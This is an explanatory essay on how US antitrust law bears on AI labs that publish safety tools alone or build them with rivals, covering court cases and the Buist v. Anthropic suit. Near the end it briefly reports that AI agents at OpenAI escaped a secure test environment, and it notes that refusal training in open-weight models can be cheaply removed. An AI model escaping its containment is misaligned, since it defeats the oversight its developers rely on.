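# Publishing AI Safety Tools Openly Instead of Developing Them with Rivals

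## Why a lab might publish a safety tool alone

Unilateral open release means that one organisation decides by itself to publish a tool under terms that let anyone use it. In AI safety, the publishers are mostly labs (companies that develop advanced AI models) and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A lab with a useful safety technique could instead enter a joint safety venture, an agreement between competing developers to build, test or share safety techniques together. US antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, is much stricter about agreements between rivals than about what one firm does by itself. A lab's lawyers may therefore prefer that it publish a tool openly rather than work on the same tool with a competitor.

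Legal caution aside, publishing a tool brings a lab bug reports, outside research and some goodwill, so labs would presumably publish some tools even if antitrust law did not exist. How much weight to give the legal motive depends on what the law forbids and what the lab gives away.

### The tools, and what a publisher releases

An evaluation framework is software for testing AI models. It gives a model questions or tasks, records the responses and applies a scoring rule, so testers do not have to rebuild these functions for every test. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is an example.

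Interpretability tools are software or trained components for studying a model's internal computation, which consists of long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, for example, is a set of trained components that break the internal activity of the company's Gemma 2 models into pieces a researcher can inspect and try to label.

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as allowed or disallowed under a policy. Developers usually use one to check users' prompts to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, marks a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe.

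Some of these tools are code and some are weights. Open-source code is readable program code under a licence that lets people run, change and share it. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who downloads open weights can run the model and train it further, but cannot tell from the numbers why it behaves as it does, and the publisher may keep the training data and training code private. Evaluation frameworks are mainly code, classifiers are mainly weights with a little code to run them, and interpretability tools can be either.

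A developer also loses control over a model when it releases the weights. As Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains, a company that serves a closed model over the internet can screen requests with classifiers and monitors, but these external safeguards do not constrain a model that people run on their own machines. Training the model to refuse certain requests helps little, because users can cheaply train the refusals away. A publisher also cannot recall code or weights once others have copies.

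### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A claim under it must meet several requirements, and a claim based on unilateral conduct fails the first.

The plaintiff must show concerted action, which means conduct that results from an agreement between separate firms rather than from similar but independent decisions. If two labs each decide to test whether their models can help with biological weapons because both have read the same research, they have not made an agreement. The International Center for Law & Economics makes the same point about prices in *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*. Firms that arrive at similar prices by reacting to the same market conditions do not break US law unless they agreed to do so.

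In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, compares several ways labs might stop work on a dangerous type of model. He shows that the legal risk depends heavily on whether the labs have an agreement. A lab that stops on its own under public pressure raises little concern. Labs face more risk if each signs a separate contract with a common auditor whose tests trigger pauses at all of them, because one firm's failed test then holds back another firm's products. A formal pact among the labs carries the most risk. The commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defectors that would make a pause hold are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

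The agreement must also restrain trade. Every contract restrains someone, so courts have long applied the statute only to unreasonable restraints. An agreement between two labs to write a safety classifier together restrains very little if each remains free to use it, ignore it or build a better one. But if the labs also promise each other not to sell a model without the classifier, they limit what customers can buy, and a plaintiff could argue that this restraint is unreasonable.

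A court then has to decide which test to apply to the restraint. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. The Supreme Court has put agreements to limit output in the same class because they so often harm competition, and an agreement between labs to hold back models is on its face an agreement to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In US courts, the plaintiff now has to show substantial harm to competition in some market first. The defendant then has to show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

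The test counts benefits to competition, and safety may not be one of them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, but would not rely on that. A respondent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, argued that the engineers' case may bar courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

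This matters less for a joint safety tool than for a joint pause. The engineers' case hurts defendants who have to argue that competition itself is the danger, but labs that share the cost of a test suite can point to cheaper testing and better products, which are ordinary competitive benefits. A court would very probably apply the rule of reason to an agreement to write such a suite, and the agreement would probably survive.

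A lab that publishes alone is still subject to Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation and which a single firm can violate. But a violation requires both monopoly power (or a dangerous probability of gaining it) and conduct that excludes rivals. It is not easy to see how giving rivals a tool would exclude them.

### Why rivals hold back from work that is probably lawful

Even if most joint safety work would survive an antitrust lawsuit, the prospect of being sued is still a deterrent. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects treble damages, so a defendant owes $30 million for a proven loss of $10 million. Private class actions tend to follow once a case is under way, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal agencies have decided not to. The International Center for Law & Economics describes rule-of-reason litigation as expensive, slow and often unpredictable,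 even for arrangements unlikely to do harm. A company's general counsel has to weigh these risks against a safety benefit that goes mostly to the public.

In practice, according to Just Security, in-house lawyers cannot give researchers general permission to call their counterparts at other labs. The lawyers have to assess the facts of each contact, which takes time, and busy researchers stop asking. The most concrete evidence concerns distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. US labs accuse Chinese competitors of doing this covertly. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can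 Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to those already on the market, and suggests, without proof, that fear of regulators was one reason.

Before collaborating, firms can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too long when a researcher has found a flaw that attackers may find next week. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, the department expedited several letters to medical suppliers that wanted to produce and distribute protective equipment and medicines faster, according to ProMarket. Even after issuing a letter, the department can still sue, and the letter does not bind private plaintiffs.

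Claims about the antitrust fear should be read with some caution, because many come from sources that favor changing the law, including the labs and the Just Security piece, which makes its own legislative proposal. The piece concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the labs apart, and legal risk is a convenient excuse for a lab that would rather not help a competitor. Some practitioners see less of an obstacle. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. The legal worry seems real, but it is much harder to say how much cooperation it has prevented.

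### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

In 1984, Congress was concerned that fear of litigation was holding back American research, so it passed a statute to make joint research legally safer. It extended the statute to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture broadly, as activities by two or more parties for purposes such as experimentation, testing basic engineering techniques, or exchanging and analysing research information. Two labs that together design a test for deceptive behaviour and run it on their models easily fit this definition.

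The rule of reason applies automatically to a venture within the definition, so no court may hold the venture illegal per se under federal antitrust law or similar state laws. A defendant who wins can also recover legal costs if the claim was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

A joint venture must notify the government to get protection from treble damages. The parties have 90 days after signing a written agreement to tell the Department of Justice and the FTC who they are and what they plan to do. The department then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The limit on damages applies only after that notice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*. A plaintiff who then wins on conduct within the scope of the notification recovers single damages, meaning the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs.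 The venture has to file again within 90 days whenever its membership changes. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has done this routinely. A U.S. Department of Justice *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* records its December 2024 filing, which added new members and gave the limit on damages as its purpose.

The agencies publish the notice without assessing the venture, so registration does not mean they approve of it. Neither side in a later antitrust case can use the agencies' handling of the filing to argue the merits. The government can still sue a registered venture, and a plaintiff can still win a case against it.

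The Act also has a large gap for AI safety. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that divide markets and most exchanges of price or cost information that the project does not reasonably require. It also excludes any agreement restricting the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of a participant's products, with narrow exceptions for what the venture itself creates, and any restriction on production outside the venture. Two labs could register a project to build a classifier, but a promise to withhold any model it flagged would fall outside the Act. That would not make the promise illegal, but ordinary Section 1 law would apply to it, making the per se rule and treble damages possible again.

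Opinions differ on how useful the Act is for the rest. Felstead believes that well-drafted safety collaborations could fit the definition. Just Security considers registration generally unavailable, because fast-moving research seldom waits for a formal contract. They seem to have different work in mind. Labs don't sign a written agreement before a phone call about a newly discovered flaw, but they easily could before spending a year building a shared evaluation framework. Building a tool together is the joint project most like an open release, and it is also the one that existing law protects best. The legal advantage of working alone is therefore smaller for tool-building than general talk of antitrust risk implies, and it is largest where a joint project would require labs to restrain one another.

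### Guidelines withdrawn and not yet replaced

For most of this century, firms also had guidance from the Department of Justice and the FTC, which issued their Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors in April 2000. The guidelines set out how the agencies defined markets, assessed information sharing and weighed harms against efficiencies. Under a safe harbor, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration if the participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The safe harbor did not cover agreements of a kind that is illegal per se or that the agencies would challenge without detailed market analysis.

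The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 without replacing them. They said the guidelines no longer offered reliable guidance for modern markets and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the statutes. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and now its chairman, dissented.

For the leading labs, the main loss was probably the explanation of how enforcers reason rather than the 20% figure, since any two or three of them together would almost certainly exceed that share of the market for advanced models. The European Union's revised exemption for joint research and development has been in force since July 2023, with a 25% threshold for competitors. European firms below that threshold have a clearer answer than American ones about whether they can collaborate, though the largest labs would probably be above it too.

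On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance on Business Collaborations* invited comments on topics including which new technologies and business models needed guidance, and gave data sharing as an example. Several respondents wrote about AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbors for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no draft appears to have come out by early December 2026.

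Most of the specialists whom the Chamber of Commerce canvassed in November rejected a formal exemption for AI safety agreements, but the most common answer was that guidance would still help. One stressed the need for prompt responses to requests for review letters. Ferguson has been less receptive to an exemption than to guidelines. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development, Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported Ferguson's personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption. New guidelines would bind only the agencies that wrote them, which is one reason some members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 to protect certain joint security work by statute.

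Until one of these efforts succeeds, publishing alone will appeal to a cautious legal department. Whether it is the better choice depends on two questions. The first is whether it really avoids the antitrust exposure of joint work. An open licence is itself a kind of contract, rivals may all come to depend on the same tool, and competitors may learn from a public announcement what a lab will do if they do the same. The second is what disadvantages publishing alone has for the lab and the public compared with cooperating. Some safety benefits exist only if several developers act together, exchange private information or make binding commitments to one another, and the published tool may also help people who want to build stronger models.

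## Wallace v. IBM and Gibson v. Cendyn: free software and shared software in court

No US court appears to have decided whether publishing an AI safety tool can break antitrust law. The closest precedents are two federal appeals court rulings about other kinds of software. In *Wallace v. IBM* (2006), a would-be competitor argued that a free software licence was an illegal agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests argued that competing hotels had broken the law by licensing the same pricing program. The defendants won both cases at an early stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Neither court heard evidence about how the software had affected competition.

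### A free licence as an alleged price-fixing agreement

Linux is a free operating system that volunteers and companies develop together. Its licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone copy and change the program. Anyone who distributes a changed version must use the same terms and, as the court read the licence, may not charge for the software. Companies can still make money from related products and services. IBM, which contributed code to Linux, supplied it with many of its servers, and Red Hat sold manuals and support.

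Daniel Wallace wanted to sell a competing operating system, either derived from Linux or written from scratch, and complained that nobody could compete with a price of zero. He sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell, alleging that they had conspired with each other and with the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, to eliminate competition. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that antitrust law protects consumers and Wallace was a would-be producer. But the Supreme Court has allowed producers to sue over predatory pricing, so on appeal Judge Frank Easterbrook examined Wallace's theory and rejected it on the merits (FindLaw, *Wallace v. International Business Machines Corporation*).

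In predatory pricing, a firm charges very low prices, competitors who cannot make a profit leave the market, and the survivor then charges monopoly prices to recover its losses. Antitrust law is concerned with the last stage, because consumers pay less until then. Wallace did not claim that Linux users would one day face monopoly prices, and he could hardly have done so, since the GPL keeps every later version free. Competitors were not leaving the market either. Easterbrook pointed out that more people used Windows than Linux, and that customers still paid for Microsoft Office and Photoshop although free substitutes existed.

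Wallace also alleged that the people who accepted the GPL were conspirators. Easterbrook described the licence as "a cooperative agreement that facilitates production of new derivative works", and wrote that agreements are lawful when they yield new products that would not arise if people acted alone. That statement goes further than the first case he cited for it, *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979). The Supreme Court held there only that the per se rule did not apply to a blanket licence for music, and sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the licence's effects.

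The price-fixing claim had some basis, because the licence set a maximum price of zero. But maximum prices usually help consumers, so courts judge them under the rule of reason. Easterbrook added that an extra user of an existing program costs its author nothing, so the efficient price for an extra copy is zero. Copyright lets authors charge more so that they can recover the cost of writing the program, but no law requires them to charge.

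Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would normally try to show that the defendants' product had a large market share. Wallace did not argue this about Linux, so the court needed only a "quick look" to reject his claim. Easterbrook concluded that "the GPL and open-source software have nothing to fear from the antitrust laws".

That sentence is broader than the case it came from. Wallace represented himself against three large companies, according to the list of counsel in the Seventh Circuit's *Wallace v. International Business Machines Corp* (2006). A plaintiff with good lawyers, suing over a tool that nearly every AI lab had adopted, would certainly raise market share. Still, no later appeals court appears to have narrowed the ruling, and its central argument, that free products rarely harm consumers, does not depend on how well Wallace argued.

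The argument also applies to AI safety tools, with one adjustment. Publishers of these tools often choose permissive licences, which let a user sell a changed version, as Apple did when it built Mac OS X on a permissively licensed variant of Unix. A permissive licence does not fix any price, so the price-fixing claim would fail at once. The defence against a predatory pricing claim is a little weaker, because the publisher could start charging for the next version after competitors had given up. But anyone could keep developing the last free version, which would limit how much the publisher could charge.

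### Separate licences for the same pricing software

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had each licensed GuestRev, pricing software now owned by Cendyn. Each hotel continuously sent GuestRev its prices and occupancy figures, and the program recommended room prices at least once a day. Cendyn advertised that its clients accepted the recommendations 90% of the time. Guests who believed they had overpaid brought a class action.

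They began by alleging a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which rivals coordinate through a common supplier, customer or other intermediary instead of directly. The intermediary is the hub, and each rival's dealings with it are a spoke. The rivals are liable for conspiring with one another only if there is also a rim, an agreement that connects them. US courts have considered such cases for more than eighty years, according to PYMNTS's *The Algorithmic Middleman in a Hub-and-Spoke Conspiracy* (2026). In one of the earliest, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which demanded among other things that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew the others had received the same proposal. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had agreed with one another by going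 along with it.

For the Las Vegas hotels, the rim would have been an agreement to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. The trial court found that the complaint alleged too little to infer one. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025), the court then dismissed, in a second order, the guests' alternative theory that the separate licences between Cendyn and each hotel unreasonably restrained trade. The guests appealed against both orders but later abandoned the hub-and-spoke claim.

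The appeals court therefore assumed that the hotels had no agreement with one another. Judge Carlos Bea wrote in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw) that an agreement among them to follow a third party's recommendations would "undoubtedly" have been illegal. Without such an agreement, the guests had to argue that the licences raised prices "in the aggregate" and that a court should therefore examine them under the rule of reason.

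Bea accepted that a software licence is an agreement within the meaning of Section 1 and, like any contract, restrains some trade. But the guests had to show a restraint in the market where they said they were harmed, the market for hotel rooms on the Strip. The licence did not limit what a hotel could do there. A hotel could reject the recommended price and also use other companies' software.

The licences did not weaken the hotels' incentive to compete either. Bea imagined a research firm that studies what Las Vegas visitors want and sells its findings to several hotels. The hotels might all learn that gamblers like to sleep late and start charging for late check-out, but they would still want to win guests from one another. Hotels that buy the same advice, even knowing that their competitors buy it, are engaging in what courts call parallel conduct, which means making similar but independent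 decisions. Section 1 does not prohibit this. If it did, a business would have to avoid any supplier that its competitors already used.

The guests cited *Plymouth Dealers' Association v. United States* (1960), in which the same court had upheld the criminal conviction of a car dealers' association over a price list that nobody had to follow. Bea distinguished the case because the dealers had agreed among themselves to use the list as a starting point. He also held that the licences together did not restrain competition for hotel rooms, because none of them did so individually.

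### The same software in Atlantic City

Two attempts to overturn *Gibson* have failed. The appeals court refused to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*. But three months later the Third Circuit allowed a very similar case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), to proceed. The defendants included Cendyn and several Atlantic City casino-hotels that used its software.

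These guests had kept their hub-and-spoke claim. They had no direct evidence of an agreement, so they relied on parallel conduct and "plus factors", which are circumstances that make independent decisions a less likely explanation. They said the hotels together rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. This is unusual for casino hotels, which also lose potential gamblers when rooms are empty. The Third Circuit reasoned that a hotel would keep its prices up in these conditions only if it knew its competitors would do the same, and wrote that it could think of no other explanation.

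The Atlantic City guests also alleged that Cendyn's program combined the hotels' private data, and that each hotel knew its recommendations used the others' current prices and occupancy figures. The *Gibson* guests had not alleged this, and Bea noted that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others. The Atlantic City hotels could override a recommended price, but allegedly only in "extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored them on how often they did so.

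Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues argue in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) that they may well. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to different allegations, above all the abandoned claim and the pooled data. This seems the better reading, since Bea never had to decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had an agreement. The rulings are still in tension over the 90% acceptance rate, which both groups of guests cited. It did not matter in Las Vegas, because a hotel might simply trust the software, but in Atlantic City it counted as evidence of an agreement.

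The treatment of private data may matter more to AI labs than the acceptance rate. *Mach v. Yardi* concerned software that recommends apartment rents. A California state court ruled for the vendor before trial because the program did not mix competitors' non-public data, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*. In the Atlantic City case, the International Center for Law & Economics asked the judges whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The Third Circuit replied that such programs run "separately and independently", whereas the guests had described a single decision-maker for most of the market.

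A safety classifier that a lab downloads resembles the spreadsheet, because it runs on the lab's own machines and doesn't have to send anything back to its publisher. A hosted moderation service that learned from several labs' traffic would look more like Cendyn's program, even if its purpose was safety. Publishing weights therefore carries less antitrust risk than offering the same classifier as a shared service.

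### One classifier, three labs and four acts

Suppose lab A, which competes with labs B and C, trains a classifier to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it chooses the score above which prompts are blocked. The two appeals court rulings help show when the labs' conduct becomes legally risky, although both concerned prices and neither court had to weigh a danger to the public.

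If Lab A decides alone to publish the classifier, there is no agreement until somebody accepts the licence. Lab A's announcements alongside the release could still become evidence of an agreement, and a monopolisation claim would not require one.

**Labs B and C adopt it separately.** B has accepted a licence from a competitor, so there is an agreement between rivals, at least formally. *Gibson* does not quite cover this, because Bea relied on the fact that Cendyn does not rent out hotel rooms when he found that its licences were not agreements between competitors. A plaintiff could therefore call A's licence a horizontal agreement, the kind that courts view with most suspicion. The plaintiff would still have to identify a restraint, and an ordinary open licence does not contain one. B may change the classifier, ignore it or use a different one. B and C have no agreement with each other,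 even if C adopted the classifier because it saw B do so.

The licence's terms could change this answer. If A required every user to block whatever the classifier flagged, or prohibited users from building a competing classifier, the licence would limit how B and C compete, and a court would have to examine its effects.

**The labs contribute code.** B's engineers fix a bug, C's engineers improve the classifier's performance in Spanish, and A merges both changes. The labs are now working together, so nobody could defend the project as unilateral. But *Wallace* supports them, because IBM also contributed code to a shared project and the court saw the result as a new product. Each lab can still copy the code and develop it separately. The project would probably survive a lawsuit, as a jointly written test suite would.

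The larger risk at this stage comes from what the engineers tell each other while they work. Exchanging information with competitors is not illegal in itself, but the Third Circuit treated it as a facilitating practice, which makes coordination easier and can support an inference of agreement. The risk depends largely on what the engineers share. A list of prompts that get past the classifier reveals little about how the labs compete for customers, but the date of C's next launch or the share of paying customers' requests that B refuses reveals a good deal.

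Outsiders may also object to a joint project. In *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc.* (D. Mass. 1995), a maker of computer security systems brought antitrust claims against Hewlett-Packard, Digital and the Open Software Foundation, through which computer makers were jointly developing an operating system. The foundation had chosen another company's security software. After years of litigation, Addamax lost because it could not show that the defendants' conduct had caused its losses. A company that sells safety classifiers might similarly object to a free one that its largest potential customers maintain together.

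**The engineers agree on a common threshold.** Suppose that out of 10,000 prompts from biology researchers, the classifier blocks 300 at a threshold of 0.5 and only 80 at 0.9. Most of the researchers are doing legitimate work, and those who are refused too often may move to a lab that blocks less. The labs therefore compete on the threshold, even if they don't realize it. If their engineers settle on 0.5 during a call, that agreement between rivals restrains competition, because B can no longer attract C's frustrated customers by choosing 0.9.

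Calling the number a recommendation would not help the labs much. The car dealers' price list was not binding either, and the Third Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's rule that "prices are fixed when they are agreed upon", even if the parties do not always keep to them. The labs also could not easily disown their engineers after putting the agreed number into their products.

It is less clear which test a court would apply. A plaintiff would describe the common threshold as an agreement to limit output and ask for the per se rule. The labs would call it a technical standard that leaves them free to compete on price and on everything else their models do. A court would more likely choose the rule of reason, because judges usually reserve the per se rule for restraints they know well. The labs would then need to show a benefit to competition, such as more predictable products for business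 customers. Under National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), they could not use public safety as a defence. Easterbrook's opinion in Wallace would not help them either, because the agreement he defended gave users more software at a lower price, while the common threshold would cause models to refuse more requests from some users.

The labs could reach the same threshold without this risk. If A publishes the classifier with a default of 0.5, and B and C each decide to keep it, their conduct is parallel and *Gibson* protects it. A plaintiff would look for plus factors, which would probably be weaker than in Atlantic City. A lab has its own reasons to block requests about biological weapons, including its reputation and fear of lawsuits, so a strict threshold makes sense even if competitors choose a looser one. The labs would lose this protection if A asked B and C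 whether they intended to keep the default and told each the other's answer. A would then be a hub, and the assurances passed between B and C could form the rim.

Labs have less freedom in the European Union, whose competition law also covers "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message through the system announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that an agency which knew of the message had joined in, unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities or rebutted the presumption in some other way. If lab A sent a similar message about thresholds to everyone using its classifier, a European lab that read it and said nothing would be in a weaker legal position than an American one.

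## Buist v. Anthropic: when public statements are alleged to be an agreement

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) in a federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the development of their models, in violation of Section 1. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* argue that the companies reached this agreement openly, in an essay and the replies to it, whereas the guests in the hotel cases tried to infer a hidden agreement from prices and software.

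The suit concerns the pace of AI development, not the release of tools. But a lab that publishes a safety test usually explains how it will use the test, and its competitors read the explanation. If a court can find an agreement in a series of public statements, that explanation may create a legal risk that the test does not.

### Offer, acceptance and confirmation

The plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to July and present the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* as an early stage of the coordination, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including senior staff from several leading labs, signed the letter that month. They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development and wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally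 slow".

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He foresaw an antitrust problem, and wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI could start "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

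The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes the remarks about a waiver as central to the case. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's unwillingness to wait as evidence of intent.

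Their complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs object only to what they see as the companies' decision to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all four may ask the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

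The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country, and they seek treble damages and an injunction. The companies did not immediately comment when Huamani contacted them. By early December 2026, neither a formal answer from the companies nor a ruling on the merits appears to have become public.

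### How much the companies committed to

If the companies ask the judge to dismiss the case, the judge will apply *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just conceivable. Such an agreement needs no signature or legal wording, but it needs a shared commitment to a common plan. Praise for a competitor's essay is not obviously a commitment. Huamani mentions no date, training limit or length of delay that any of the four accepted. Altman's remark is ambiguous too, since a lab can give the public confidence in its safety work without slowing anything down.

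Lehane's confirmation is more damaging than any of the replies because it shows that three of the companies were also talking in private. But they could have spent those weeks discussing testing methods or security incidents. Courts have generally held that contact between competitors shows an opportunity to conspire, which is not enough on its own. The case against SpaceXAI is weaker because Lehane did not name it.

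*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives more detail but is a less reliable source, since ChatGPT wrote its analysis of the case. According to this analysis, the plaintiffs also allege that a working group had existed since July and that the labs had discussed an industry standards organisation. It concludes that the plaintiffs have a respectable argument for access to the companies' internal records but have not yet shown an unlawful agreement. That seems about right for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A judge could reasonably allow the claim to proceed because of the private talks, even if the public statements alone would not be enough.

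The inference from the companies' legal caution is much weaker. Firms that are unsure whether a joint project is lawful are supposed to ask, which is why business review letters exist. If asking permission were good evidence of guilt, lawyers would advise clients against it. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait could equally mean that its lawyers already considered the planned work legal.

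The companies also have a defence that did not arise in the hotel cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads could jointly campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, because antitrust law does not punish attempts to influence the government. Much of the September exchange was about what the government should do. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, a request they can lawfully make together.

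The protection ends when competitors carry out the restraint themselves. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted a change in the law that many people thought they deserved, but the Supreme Court still held that their boycott was illegal per se. By the same reasoning, the labs may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows everyone down, but they may not agree among themselves to slow down in the meantime.

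If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies will struggle to argue that it did not restrain competition. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Pollution controls would have protected the public, whereas the AI companies say the public is safer if they hold back. But in both cases competitors allegedly agreed on how fast to improve their products, and customers normally benefit when competitors race to improve them.

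### What a slower chatbot costs a subscriber

A private plaintiff seeking damages must also show a financial loss. The subscribers argue that their subscriptions are worth less if the companies agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", a phrase from the complaint quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Courts accept that lower quality, like higher prices, can harm consumers, but a loss of quality is harder to measure.

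A lawsuit over a few dollars per person can seriously threaten a company. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and the agreement delays a better model from January to April. If the better model would have been worth $5 a month more to the subscriber at the same price, the subscriber loses $15. For ten million subscribers, the loss is $150 million, which a court would triple to $450 million.

To win that money, the subscribers would have to prove that the model would have been ready in January, that the agreement caused the delay, and that the improvement was worth $5 a month. They sued six days after Amodei's essay, when the alleged agreement had had little time to delay anything. Labs also delay models for many other reasons. Eight days after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time because its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment.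 The escape gave OpenAI an obvious reason of its own to pause, though a plaintiff might argue that OpenAI was following the agreement.

The request for an injunction avoids some of these difficulties because the plaintiffs need to show only that a violation threatens to harm them. A judge could forbid the companies to discuss their development schedules with each other, but could not sensibly order a lab to train models faster. A broadly worded ban on these discussions might also discourage lawful conversations about safety.

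### Talking to competitors through the press

The plaintiffs describe what competition lawyers call signalling, in which a firm uses a public statement to tell rivals what it will do, or would do if they did the same. US courts have had trouble with signalling for decades because the same statement can inform customers and reassure competitors.

The leading case for the defence is *du Pont v. FTC* (1984), usually known as *Ethyl*. Four companies made the lead compounds that refiners added to petrol to stop engines knocking. They gave customers at least 30 days' notice of price increases and quoted prices that included delivery, and some promised customers that nobody else would get a lower price. The Federal Trade Commission treated these habits as facilitating practices because each manufacturer could see what the others planned to charge and had less reason to offer secret discounts. It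 did not claim that the companies had agreed on any of them.

The appeals court set aside the commission's order. It held that the commission needed evidence that a company had acted with an anticompetitive purpose, or at least that it had no legitimate business reason of its own. The manufacturers had such reasons, because customers wanted notice so they could plan, and Ethyl had adopted the practices when it was the only producer and so had no competitor to signal to.

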